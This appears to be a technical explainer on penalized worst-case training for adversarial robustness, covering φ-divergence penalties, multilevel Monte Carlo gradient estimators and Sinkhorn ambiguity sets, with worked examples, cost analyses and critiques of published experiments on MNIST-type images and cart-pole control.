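The quadratic penalty is half the χ²-divergence. It gives no weight to changes whose loss is below μ and weights the others in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ. The best μ makes E[max(L − μ, 0)] equal η. This average falls as μ rises, so bisection finds the solution. In the spike example with η = 1, the average is 1.17 at μ = 1.6, which is too large, and 0.89 at μ = 2, which is too small, and the solution is about 1.81. Bisection reuses the losses already computed, so it needs no further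 passes through the network.

The absolute-value and hinge penalties behave differently because φ grows only linearly. Moving a unit of probability from one place to another adds 2η to the absolute-value penalty, η for the removal and η for the addition. The adversary therefore moves all the probability from places where the loss is more than 2η below the maximum to where the loss is highest. The hinge penalty counts only the addition, so the threshold is η, and a hinge penalty of strength 2η is the same as an absolute-value penalty of strength η.

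Both of their objectives still contain M, the largest loss in the ball, which adversarial training has to search for. Replacing M with the largest loss among a few random samples would usually give too low a value. The worst-case densities that Wang and colleagues print for these penalties omit the probability that moves to the maximum, so they generally integrate to less than 1. If the maximum is at a single point, densities can approach the worst case but never reach it exactly.

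The next table gives the objective for the data point at 2. The plain average loss over its ball is 2.76, and the largest is 10.

| Penalty | η = 5 | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator, α = 0.2 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Entropic | 3.64 | 7.70 | 9.77 |
| Quadratic | 3.35 | 5.70 | 9.55 |
| Absolute value | 2.76 | 8.20 | 9.82 |
| Hinge | 5.50 | 9.10 | 9.91 |

The same η restricts the adversary more under some penalties than others. At η = 1, the entropic adversary puts 99.7% of the probability in the spike and the quadratic adversary puts 82% there. At η = 5, the absolute-value adversary moves no probability, because no move gains more than its penalty of 10.

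Wang and colleagues recommend the entropic or the quadratic penalty, the only two of the five that both avoid the search for M and approach adversarial training as η shrinks. The entropic formula needs no bisection, but its exponentials can overflow when η is small, as they can when reweighting clean data. Subtracting the largest sampled loss before taking exponentials prevents the overflow, though one sample may still receive nearly all the weight. The quadratic formula is more stable for small η because it contains no exponentials.

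### Shrinking the penalty to zero

Wang and colleagues prove that the objective converges to the adversarial training loss as η goes to zero, provided that φ(t) is finite for every t ≥ 0. A simple strategy for the adversary shows why. Suppose the loss is within a small margin ε of its maximum M on a fraction v of the ball. If the adversary spreads all the probability evenly over that fraction, the ratio is 1/v there and 0 elsewhere, so the objective is at least

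M − ε − η[vφ(1/v) + (1 − v)φ(0)].

The bracket is a fixed finite number, so the penalty vanishes as η shrinks. For any margin, a continuous loss is within that margin of its maximum on some positive fraction of the ball, so the objective approaches M.

The indicator penalty fails this condition because its φ is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it. Multiplying zero or infinity by η changes neither, so the penalty's row in the table is constant. With α = 0.2, the adversary must spread its probability over at least a fifth of the ball, but the spike fills only a tenth. Half the probability therefore stays outside the spike, and the objective stays at 6.20. The user could make α smaller, but then α would control how concentrated the adversary's distribution can be, as η does for the other penalties.

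Convergence holds as η goes to zero, but how small η has to be depends heavily on which of the two recommended penalties is used. For a distribution concentrated on a fraction v of the ball, the entropic penalty is η log(1/v), while the quadratic penalty is η(1/v − 1)/2, which is far larger when v is small.

| Fraction of the ball | Entropic cost | Quadratic cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3η | 4.5η |
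| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9η | about 500η |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8η | about 500,000η |

Harmful regions can be far smaller than this for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each has a one in four chance of moving at least halfway to its limit in the harmful direction. All of them do so in a fraction (1/4)³⁰⁷² of the ball, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰. The entropic penalty for concentrating there is about 4,259η, which is tolerable if η is around 0.0001. The quadratic penalty is more than 10¹⁸⁴⁹η. An attacker can often cause an error with much smaller changes, but a search using a quadratic penalty with any practical η will probably fall well short of the worst case on images. The quadratic penalty's numerical stability for small η is less of an advantage than it seems, because it would need a much smaller η than the entropic penalty to give an equally strong adversary.

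### What the penalty does when ρ is small

For small changes, a straight line approximates the loss around each input. Write the changed input as x + ρb, where b is uniform on the unit ball, and let g be the gradient of the loss at x. The loss is then about L(x) + ρgᵀb, where gᵀb is the sum of the products of matching entries. Putting this into the dual, with C = ρ/η, gives

L(x) + ρ × inf over m of m + (1/C) E[φ*(C(gᵀb − m))].

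Training on the penalized worst case is therefore approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradients. Wang and colleagues show that the form of this penalty depends on how ρ/η changes as ρ shrinks.

| Limit of ρ/η | Penalty added to the average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Infinity | ρ × the average over the data of the largest value of gᵀb |
| Zero | ρ²/(2ηφ″(1)) × the average over the data of the variance of gᵀb |
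| A constant C | ρ × the average over the data of the minimum over m above |

If ρ/η goes to infinity, the adversary can concentrate on the most harmful direction. The largest value of gᵀb is then a norm of the gradient, which is its Euclidean length if the attack has a Euclidean limit and the sum of its absolute values if the attack has a limit per colour value. The ∞-Wasserstein ball without a divergence gives the same penalty, as in the first-order approximation of Bai and colleagues. The trained model has to keep its loss flat in the worst direction around each image.

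If ρ/η goes to zero, the divergence penalty keeps the adversary from concentrating on the worst changes, so it tilts the uniform distribution only slightly towards harmful ones. The penalty added to the training loss is then the variance of the loss under random changes, and the model learns to give steady results under noise. Reweighting clean data with a χ² penalty produced a similar term, but it measured variance across training examples rather than across changes to a single example. In a talk on the paper, Wang and colleagues describe this limit as a hedge against white noise and the gradient-norm limit as a hedge against adversarial attack.

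The entropic and quadratic penalties behave alike in the variance limit, since φ″(1) = 1 for both. The formula doesn't apply to the absolute-value penalty, whose φ has a kink at t = 1. The formula also requires η to be small, because the straight-line approximation of the loss leaves out a curvature term proportional to ρ². The variance term is proportional to ρ²/η, so it outweighs the curvature term when η is small.

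Models can rank differently under the two limits. Suppose one model's loss has a gradient of 1 at a single pixel and another's has a gradient of 0.1 at each of 100 pixels. With a limit of ρ per pixel, the attacker can raise the first loss by ρ and the second by 10ρ. The variance of gᵀb is one third of the sum of the squared gradients. That sum is 1 for both models, so the variance is 1/3 for both. A variance penalty is therefore the same for both models, although the second is ten times as vulnerable. The linear classifier with 1,000 pixels was easy to attack for the same reason, because its many small gradients added up.

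Between the limits, a constant ratio C gives a family of penalties that moves from the variance to the norm as C grows. For the entropic penalty and a limit per colour value, the average over b has a closed form. The penalty for one image is the sum over colour values of

η log(sinh(u)/u), where u = ρ|gᵢ|/η.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i, and sinh(u) is (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2. The table compares the exact penalty for this linear loss with the variance formula. It assumes an image with 3,072 colour values and equal gradients, where the worst allowed change with ρ = 8/255 would raise the loss by 3.

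| η | ρ/η | Penalty | Share of the worst case | Variance formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 0.47 | 16% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 314 | 2.09 | 70% | 4.9 |
| 0.00001 | 3,137 | 2.84 | 95% | 49 |

At a ratio of 31, the objective is still almost a pure noise penalty. This is because the transition depends on u, which compares η with the effect of changing a single colour value, and each value in an image has only a tiny effect. To reach 70% of the worst case, η must be 30,000 times smaller than the loss increase the attacker can cause. To reach 95%, it must be 300,000 times smaller. Real gradients are uneven, so the transition would be more gradual than in this example, but the scale should be similar.

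As with the other fixed penalties, the adversary weakens as the model improves. If training halves the gradients, u halves too, which moves the objective towards the noise penalty.

### From the training data to the population

Wang and colleagues also bound the gap between the objective's value on a training sample and its value on the whole population. The penalized objective never magnifies differences between models. If the losses of two models differ by at most 0.01 everywhere in the ball around an example, their objectives for that example also differ by at most 0.01, whatever η is. Standard arguments that count the distinct models in a class therefore carry over from ordinary training, with a gap that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bounds grow with the complexity of the class and are usually loose for deep networks. They apply to the penalized loss, so a small gap doesn't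 by itself guarantee high accuracy under attack.

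## Adding a φ-divergence penalty to the worst-case search: cost and test results

The penalized objective contains an average over all allowed versions of an image. No program can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from random samples. Whether this takes less computation than an attack depends on how many samples a good estimate needs.

### One update of the model

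In its simplest form, an update has four steps:

1. Draw a training example x and m random points from the ball of radius ρ around it.
2. Run the m points through the network to get their losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ.
3. Find the weights that the penalized adversary would give these m points.
4. Update the model with the weighted average of the gradients at the m points.

With the KL penalty, the weights in step 3 are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/η). For other penalties, a bisection search over the m losses finds the weights.

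Suppose the loss around the data point at 2 equals the position, except between 2.35 and 2.45, where it spikes to 10. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 1, suppose the four samples are 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4. The last sample lies in the spike and gets 99.9% of the weight, so the model trains almost entirely on that harmful change. If the last sample is 2.3 instead, the weights are 0.16, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.33, and the update is close to ordinary training on noisy inputs, because the weights can only favour a harmful change that has been sampled.

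### The bias from too few samples

Estimates from a finite sample are too low on average, for the same reason as in minibatch reweighting of clean data. For the data point at 2 with η = 1, the expected estimates are:

| Random samples | Expected value of the objective |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.76 (the plain average) |
| 2 | 3.37 |
| 8 | 5.51 |
| 128 | 7.66 |
| Whole ball | 7.70 |

Eight samples miss the spike 43% of the time, but 128 samples almost never do. Wang and colleagues prove that the bias of the objective is at most a constant divided by m, the number of samples, if the quantiles of the loss over the ball change gradually. A narrow, high peak makes this constant large. In the spike example, the quantiles jump from 2.5 to 10, so no constant is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

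### The randomized multilevel estimator

Using 128 samples for every image would remove most of the bias in this example, but training would take 128 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues use multilevel Monte Carlo to get the same expected gradient from about four samples per image. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) traces this variant to Blanchet and Glynn. Levy and colleagues had already used it to reweight clean data, and Wang and colleagues apply it to the random points around each image.

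Let A₀ be the expected gradient with one sample, A₁ with two, A₂ with four, and so on up to A₇ with 128. Then

A₇ = A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (A₇ − A₆).

For each image, the estimator picks one of these eight terms at random, estimates it and divides the result by the probability of picking it. On average the eight terms add up to A₇, so the estimator has the same bias as the 128-sample estimator.

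The probability of picking a term halves at each level. With a maximum level of 7, level 0 has a probability of 128/255 and uses one sample, level 1 has 64/255 and uses two, and level 7 has 1/255 and uses 128. Each of the eight levels contributes 128/255 of a sample on average, so a draw uses an average of 1,024/255, or about 4.02, samples.

To estimate one of the differences, the program draws all the samples for the higher level, computes their weighted gradient, and subtracts the average of the weighted gradients from the two halves. Suppose level 1 comes up and the two samples are 2.0 and 2.4, with losses of 2 and 10 and gradients g₁ and g₂. The full set puts nearly all the weight on g₂. Each half has only one point, so their average is (g₁ + g₂)/2. The difference is about (g₂ − g₁)/2, and dividing by 64/255 gives about 2(g₂ − g₁). A descent step using this estimate lowers the loss at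 the harmful point and raises it at the harmless one.

If both points had the same loss, the difference would be zero, because the adversary would also weight them equally in the full set. Reusing the samples therefore keeps the corrections small when the points have similar losses.

Level 0 is ordinary training on one randomly perturbed copy of the image, because a single sample always gets all the weight. Only the corrections at levels 1 to 7 make the method different from training with random noise.

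### The cost of an update

Wang and colleagues use a 15-step iterated attack as a baseline. The next table lists passes and arithmetic operations, counted in the same way as for PGD training.

| Training method | Passes per image | Operations relative to ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| One-step attack | 2 | 1.7 |
| Randomized estimator, maximum level 7 | about 4 | about 4 |
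| 15-step attack | 16 | 11 |
| Plain estimator, 128 samples | 128 | 128 |

The plain estimator requires far more computation than the attack it is meant to replace. The randomized estimator needs a quarter of the passes and a little over a third of the operations of the 15-step attack. However, it needs more than twice the operations of a one-step attack, and more passes than the fastest single-step methods on CIFAR-10, which use two.

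The method can process its samples in parallel, unlike the attack steps, so the saving in time could be larger than the saving in operations. Variation in batch size reduces this advantage. With 128 images in a batch and a separate level for each, the number of perturbed copies averages 514, with a standard deviation of about 120. Hardware works most efficiently on batches of constant size, and a program has to reserve enough memory for the large ones.

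No published training times show how these effects balance out. Wang and colleagues give none in the paper or its appendices. Wang's thesis reports timings for a related method based on Sinkhorn ambiguity sets, but not for this one.

### Fewer samples, noisier gradients

The randomized estimator has the same bias as an estimate from 128 samples, but higher variance. At level 7 it multiplies a correction by 255, so an important gradient may appear rarely and then dominate the update.

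Wang and colleagues bound this noise. If no gradient is longer than G and the program finds the weights exactly, the expected squared length of the estimate is at most 2G² for the plain estimator and 48CG² for the randomized one at maximum level 7. C is an upper limit on the χ²-divergence between the adversary's weights on the samples and equal weights. For a convex loss, the number of updates gradient training needs is proportional to the expected squared length. Multiplying by the samples per update gives total sample counts proportional to 2 × 128 = 256 for the plain estimator and 48C × 4.02 = 193C for the randomized one. By these bounds, the randomized estimator needs fewer samples in total at level 7 only if C is below about 1.3.

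When nearly all the weight falls on one of 128 samples, the divergence is about 127. The bounds are worst-case limits, so the actual noise may be much lower, but the saving is least certain when η is small and the adversary concentrates the weight on a few points.

Other uses of the technique have the same trade-off. *Gradient-Free Approaches is a Key to an Efficient Interaction with Markovian Stochasticity* (2026) analyses a multilevel estimator for training with correlated noise. Its parameter B controls the number of samples at the lowest level, and M limits how much larger than that the biggest sample can be. The method reduces the bias by a factor of BM but the variance only by a factor of B. Levy and colleagues could omit the correction when reweighting clean data, but using a single sample in the penalized search is just training with noise.

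### Complexity bounds

Wang and colleagues also compare the two estimators by the total number of samples needed to reach a precision δ. For a convex loss, this means an objective within δ of its minimum on average. For a nonconvex loss, such as that of a neural network, it means a point where the gradient of the objective is at most about δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| Loss | Penalty | Plain estimator | Randomized estimator |
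| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex | general φ, under conditions | δ⁻³ | δ⁻² |
| Smooth and nonconvex | KL only | δ⁻⁶ | δ⁻⁴ |

In the convex case, training to precision δ takes about δ⁻² updates with either estimator. The plain estimator needs about 1/δ samples per update to keep its bias below δ, while the randomized one needs only about log(1/δ). In the nonconvex case, training takes about δ⁻⁴ updates, and the plain estimator needs about δ⁻² samples for each. Making δ ten times smaller in this case therefore multiplies the total number of samples by about a million with the plain estimator and by about 10,000 with the randomized one.

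The randomized bounds have the same powers of δ as those for ordinary stochastic gradient training. This is a theoretical advantage over PGD training, which isn't guaranteed to find the worst change for a neural network. But the bounds apply to the penalized objective at a fixed η, and they give little information about how much the computation grows as η shrinks and the objective approaches the adversarial training loss.

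That growth can be enormous. In the nonconvex proof by Wang and colleagues, the constants grow like exp(4B/η), where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 3 and η = 0.9, the value used in the experiments below, this factor is about 600,000. With η = 0.1, it is about 10⁵². Actual training may need far fewer samples than the proof allows for, but the bound doesn't show that approaching the worst case takes few samples.

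The theorems also assume plain gradient steps, with a projection if the parameters have to stay in a set, while the experiments use Adam. In Adam, a rare correction with a factor of 255 can shrink the steps that follow it. *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2026) studies multilevel gradients inside adaptive optimizers, but for gradients from Markov chain sampling.

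### Experiments on small images

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST characters from old Japanese texts. The set-up largely follows that of Sinha and colleagues, using a network with three convolutional layers, smooth ELU activations and a final fully connected layer. Every model trained for 30 epochs with a step size of 0.001.

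The new method used the KL penalty and the randomized estimator with a maximum level of 7. All the robust methods had ρ = 0.45, and the penalty strength was η = 2ρ = 0.9. The baselines were:

- ordinary training (ERM);
- the fast gradient method (FGM), which trains on a one-step attack;
- iterated FGM, which trains on a 15-step attack and is close to PGD training, but starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point.

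The tests used 15-step projected gradient attacks and uniform white noise. Each came in two versions, one that limited the Euclidean length of the change and one that limited the change to each pixel. Wang and colleagues report that their method had lower error rates than all the baselines throughout and did especially well against large perturbations.

The sizes of the perturbations matter for interpreting this result. The plots in Wang's thesis give them as fractions of the average image size, with both sizes measured the same way.

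| Dataset | Largest white noise | Largest attack | Top of the error scale, per-pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.20 (Euclidean), 0.96 (per pixel) | 0.08 | about 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.48 | 0.03 | about 50% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.48 | 0.03 | about 16% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, nearly every image has a pixel close to 1, so the per-pixel fractions roughly equal the actual changes in brightness. The strongest attack on MNIST then changes each pixel by about 0.08, compared with the 0.3 common in MNIST tests. The attacks also seem mild judging by the error scales, since even the worst of the four methods classified around three quarters of the attacked MNIST digits correctly. Only the white noise in these results involves "large perturbations".

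White noise is a favourable test for this method. The reference distribution is uniform over the ball, so the method trains on the same kind of noise that the test adds, although the largest test noise exceeds ρ. A natural extra baseline would train on uniform noise alone, which corresponds to a very large η. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the divergence penalty rather than random noise.

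Using the same ρ for every method may also have put the baselines at a disadvantage in the attack tests. In a talk on the paper, Wang and colleagues describe FGM with a limit on the change to each pixel. If ρ = 0.45 is such a limit, the training attack can nearly erase the image, because a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. A baseline trained against changes this large may lose accuracy against changes of 0.08 or 0.03. The penalized adversary is much milder at the same ρ, so it would be fairer to choose the best ρ for each method separately.

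Wang and colleagues didn't test this method on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, so its results can't be compared directly with the 50% robust accuracy that good single-step methods reach on a ResNet-18. They also didn't compare it with TRADES or with PGD training that uses averaged weights. The May 2025 thesis contains the same image experiments.

### Balancing a pole

The evidence is clearer in a small control problem. Wang and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart. Their robust version replaces the estimated value of the next state with a soft minimum of the values of random nearby states, using the log-mean-exp formula with the sign reversed. The agent therefore prefers actions that still work if the next state is slightly worse than expected.

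They then tested the trained agents with altered physics. The table gives the average reward and its error over ten trials.

| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 469 ± 19 | 487 ± 9 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 ± 29 | 394 ± 12 |
| Pole half as long | 356 ± 29 | 443 ± 10 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 ± 21 | 418 ± 14 |

The robust agent earned more than twice the reward of ordinary Q-learning with the heavy pole and did no worse under the original physics. It also learned faster, which Wang suggests may be because the perturbed states made it explore more. Ordinary Q-learning was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether random sampling works better than searching for the worst nearby state.

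The cart-and-pole state has only four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Random samples cover a four-dimensional ball reasonably well, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so they would cover a ball around it much less well.

### A linear illustration with 784 inputs

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement on a trained network. Suppose the loss is linear with a gradient of 1 at each of 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to ρ. The worst change increases every pixel by ρ, which raises the loss by 784ρ.

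A random point in the ball changes each pixel by an independent amount between −ρ and ρ, and most of these changes cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √(784/3) × ρ, or about 16ρ. The highest of 128 such sums averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

| Quantity | Increase in loss | Share of the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst allowed change | 784ρ | 100% |
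| Exact penalized objective, η = 2ρ | 65ρ | 8% |
| Best of 128 random samples | 42ρ | 5% |
| Objective estimated from 128 samples | about 33ρ | 4% |

The exact objective comes from the formula η log(sinh(u)/u) for each pixel, with u = ρ/η = 0.5. It captures only 8% of the worst case, because the penalty keeps the adversary from concentrating on the most harmful changes. Sampling then loses about half of that 8%.

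More samples would help very slowly. The exact adversary's distribution has a KL divergence of about 32 from the uniform one, so representing it by sampling would take roughly e³² points, or nearly 10¹⁴, and the estimator's maximum level would have to rise from 7 to about 46. A single FGM step finds the full 784ρ with one extra pass.

The same calculation with four inputs gives a very different result. The worst increase is 4ρ, and the best of 128 random samples averages about 2.8ρ, or 70% of it. This would fit the good results with the cart and pole.

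A gradient of 1 at every pixel makes the objective too hard to sample at these settings, but it is also unrealistically large, since the worst change with ρ = 0.45 would raise the loss by 353. If we scale the gradients so that the worst increase is 3, the estimate needs far fewer samples, but the objective becomes even weaker. With η = 0.9, it adds only about 0.002 to the average loss, less than 0.1% of the worst-case increase, so using it is almost the same as training on noise.

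In response to the comparison with gradient attacks, Wang and colleagues argue that those attacks don't find the worst change either. FGM uses a linear approximation of the loss around the original input, which can be poor when ρ is large. Their example is a small network with one input between −5 and 5 and several local maxima. Following the slope at zero leads to the wrong maximum, while samples spread over the interval would reveal the right one.

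The objection holds for a one-step attack on a strongly curved loss. It is weaker against an iterated attack, which recomputes the gradient at every step, although it too can stop at a local maximum. The one-dimensional example also leaves out the main difficulty for random sampling, the number of dimensions. Deep networks are not linear, so the figures above don't establish how the two approaches compare on real images. But uniform-noise training failed in Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment, which suggests that random points miss most of the harmful changes in practice too.

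An easy, direct test would be to give the 15-step attack and the random sampler the same number of passes through one trained network, then compare the highest losses they find at several values of ρ.

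## Sinkhorn ambiguity sets

The penalized search keeps a hard limit on how far each input can move. A Sinkhorn ambiguity set replaces that limit with a penalty on distance, as Wasserstein DRO does, and adds a divergence penalty that keeps the adversary's distribution spread out. The divergence penalty makes the dual smooth, so random samples can again replace the search.

### Transport cost plus an entropy penalty

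Marco Cuturi introduced the Sinkhorn distance in 2013 as a version of the Wasserstein distance that is faster to compute. In *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Wang, Gao and Xie used it to build ambiguity sets. Their method with a hard limit followed three years later.

Let γ be a transport plan that turns the training data into a distribution P, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving a unit of probability from x to x′. The Sinkhorn distance is the smallest value, over all such plans, of

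average of c(x, x′) under γ + ε × KL(γ, γ₀).

The reference plan γ₀ draws x from the training data and x′ independently from a fixed reference measure, such as ordinary volume. The number ε sets the strength of the entropy penalty, and ε = 0 leaves only the transport cost.

The two terms merge into one. The cost c equals −ε log exp(−c/ε), so it can go inside the logarithm of the KL term. Up to a constant, the total becomes

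ε × the average over x of KL(Pₓ, Kₓ),

where Pₓ is the distribution to which the plan sends x, and Kₓ is a kernel around x with density proportional to exp(−c(x, x′)/ε). If c is half the squared distance, Kₓ is a Gaussian with mean x and variance ε in every direction.

A Sinkhorn ball is therefore a kind of KL ball around a blurred copy of the data. The blur removes the support limitation, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region. But the original data lie outside the ball, because their KL divergence from the blurred data is infinite. The smallest ball contains only the blurred data, and training on it is ordinary training with Gaussian noise.

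### Deriving the dual

Let B be the radius after subtracting the constant, so the adversary must keep ε times the average of KL(Pₓ, Kₓ) at or below B. As with the Wasserstein ball, a price λ on the budget gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss:

λB + average over x of the maximum over Pₓ of [expected loss under Pₓ − λε KL(Pₓ, Kₓ)].

Each maximum is the familiar KL-penalized problem with strength η = λε, and its solution is the log-mean-exp objective. The best bound is therefore

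inf over λ ≥ 0 of λB + average over x of η log E[exp(L(x′)/η)], where x′ is drawn from Kₓ.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this equals the worst expected loss, by constructing a distribution that attains it. That distribution moves x to x′ with density proportional to exp((L(x′) − λc(x, x′))/η). It spreads its mass over the whole space, whereas a worst-case Wasserstein distribution puts all its mass on at most n + 1 points for n training examples.

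As ε shrinks to zero with λ fixed, the log-mean-exp becomes a maximum, which recovers the Wasserstein dual and its search over inputs. For any positive ε, the dual contains only averages over the kernel, so the loss doesn't have to be concave in the input. The fast matrix algorithm that made the Sinkhorn distance popular doesn't help here, because it computes the distance between two known distributions, and this problem requires finding the worst-case distribution.

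### A price instead of a hard limit

With the hard-ball cost, the kernel is uniform on the ball and the formula gives the KL version of the penalized search. With a finite cost, the adversary can move an input any distance if the loss rises enough to outweigh the cost.

Suppose the three points are at 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is x with a spike of 10 between 2.35 and 2.45. The cost is half the squared distance and ε = 0.04, so the kernel has a standard deviation of 0.2. At λ = 25, which means η = 1, the adversary moves 99% of the probability at 2 into the spike and leaves the point at 1 near its original position. At λ = 7.5, it also moves 98% of the probability at 1 into the spike, a distance of about 1.4, which is far beyond the hard limit of 0.5 in the earlier examples.

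Random sampling would almost certainly miss this second move, because a draw from the kernel around 1 has about a seven in a trillion chance of landing in the spike. The formula allows distant changes, but in practice the kernel's width and the number of samples determine which changes affect training.

The same gap between the formula and its estimate occurs with linear losses. If the gradient has length g, the exact log-mean-exp exceeds the loss at x by g²/(2λ), whatever ε is. The penalized Wasserstein search gives the same increase, so the entropy penalty doesn't weaken the objective here. But the worst-case distribution is the kernel shifted by g/λ along the gradient, and if that shift is many standard deviations long, a practical number of samples from the kernel won't represent it.

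### Training time and first tests

For a fixed λ, Wang and colleagues train with the multilevel estimator. To enforce a given radius, they add an outer search over λ, which they call bisection. In each round, they train at two values of λ and discard a third of the interval. Narrowing the interval from 0.5–50 to a width of 0.5 would take 12 rounds, or at least 24 training runs. In their image tests, they avoid this search by tuning λ as a hyperparameter.

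Those tests used linear classifiers trained on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacks changed the features directly, so the results don't show how the full network would respond to changed pixels. As attack size increased, error rates rose more slowly for Sinkhorn DRO than for ERM, KL-ball DRO or Wasserstein DRO. But Wang and colleagues could solve the Wasserstein problem only with a gradient heuristic, which they said gave unsatisfactory classifiers.

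Wang, Gao and Xie, in *Supplementary for “Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization”*, give average training times in seconds. The Wasserstein and Sinkhorn columns use the squared-distance cost.

| Dataset | ERM | KL ball | Wasserstein | Sinkhorn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 37.2 | 60.1 | 166 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.6 | 51.7 | 140 | 80.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.1 | 102 | 259 | 143 |
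| STL-10 | 3.42 | 5.15 | 14.2 | 8.61 |

Sinkhorn training took about two and a half times as long as ERM and a little over half as long as the Wasserstein heuristic. Each sample here passes through only one linear layer, so the ratios may be quite different for a deep network.

Whether Sinkhorn DRO is faster than Wasserstein DRO also depends on how the Wasserstein problem is solved. In a stock-ordering problem with 100 samples, the Wasserstein method had to use a grid of positions and took 27 seconds, while Sinkhorn DRO took 0.06 seconds. In a portfolio problem with 400 samples and 30 assets, the Wasserstein problem had an exact convex formulation and took 0.023 seconds, while Sinkhorn DRO took 0.16 seconds.

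### Other divergences and the nested dual

*Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu) replaces the KL term with any φ-divergence. It also drops the 2021 analysis's assumption that the loss is convex and bounded, which neural networks don't satisfy. It fixes λ from the start, so the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus λ times the generalized distance.

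The price again applies to the transport plan, so the problem splits into one problem per training input. For a fixed x, all that matters about a changed input x′ is its net loss, s = L(x′) − λc(x, x′). The adversary chooses how to reweight the values of s, subject to the weight ratios averaging 1, and a variable μ enforces that condition as it did for clean data. With η = λε, the dual is

average over x of inf over μ of μ + E[(ηφ)*(L(x′) − λc(x, x′) − μ)], where x′ is drawn from the reference measure.

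This is the penalized search objective with the transport cost subtracted from the loss. For the KL divergence, the optimal μ has a closed form and the transport cost can be combined with the reference measure to form the kernel, which gives the original Sinkhorn dual. For most other divergences, the transport cost stays inside the expectation and μ has to be found by a separate search for each training input.

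Yang and colleagues mostly use the χ²-divergence, for which the weight ratio is 1 + (s − μ)/(2η), or 0 if that is negative. Suppose the samples around the point at 2 are 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4, with λ = η = 1. Their net losses s are 1.52, 1.90, 2.18 and 9.92. At μ = 2 the ratios average 1.94 instead of the required 1, so μ is too low. At μ = 4.05 the ratios are 0, 0, 0.07 and 3.93, which average 1. The sample at 2.4, which is in the spike, then gets 98% of the weight.

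### Nested stochastic gradient descent

The training procedure has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Draw a training input x.
2. Take several gradient steps on μ, each using a small batch of random x′. A step raises μ if the average ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the average is below 1.
3. Update the model with the gradients at the sampled x′, weighted by their ratios.

Nested optimization problems generally require second derivatives, because the inner solution depends on the model. Here that dependence has no first-order effect at the best μ, so the weighted gradients are enough. The inner loop can also stop early. Raising μ never raises any ratio, so the errors in the ratios all have the same sign and cannot cancel in the average. If the ratios average 1.05 instead of 1 and no gradient is longer than G, the expected update is off by at most 0.05G.

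Fixing λ makes the outer search unnecessary. Yang and colleagues reject multilevel sampling because it would draw several training inputs for each update, and each input would need its own inner loop for μ. They argue that these extra loops would limit the benefit of the lower variance and complicate backpropagation.

Their guarantee is weak by comparison. Reaching a point where the gradient has size about δ takes at most about δ⁻⁸ samples, so making δ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 million. Larger batches reduce the number of sequential steps to about δ⁻⁴ but not the number of samples. The bound for the multilevel estimator with a hard limit and a KL penalty grows like δ⁻⁴, though it assumes a bounded loss.

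### Tests under attack

Yang and colleagues compared their method with ERM, φ-divergence DRO on clean data, and the Sinkhorn DRO of Wang and colleagues. In one test, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST for 100 epochs and attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method, which accumulates gradient directions over its steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

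| Attack and limit | ERM | φ-divergence DRO | Sinkhorn DRO | Generalized Sinkhorn DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.5 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 79.2 | 60.3 | 83.1 | 89.8 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 40.0 | 16.9 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 81.2 | 62.3 | 85.1 | 91.3 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 34.3 | 7.9 | 46.6 | 66.2 |
| PGD, Euclidean length 1.2 | 51.4 | 18.9 | 55.5 | 74.0 |
| Momentum, 0.01 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 83.2 | 80.6 |
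| Momentum, 0.05 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 52.1 | 58.0 |

φ-divergence DRO did much worse than ERM under FGSM and PGD. Yang and colleagues suggest that its objective is hard to optimize with plain gradient descent. That may be part of the explanation, but its clean accuracy was within a point of ERM's, and its objective never rewarded the network for resisting changed inputs. The harm isn't consistent, since φ-divergence DRO beat ERM under the momentum attack.

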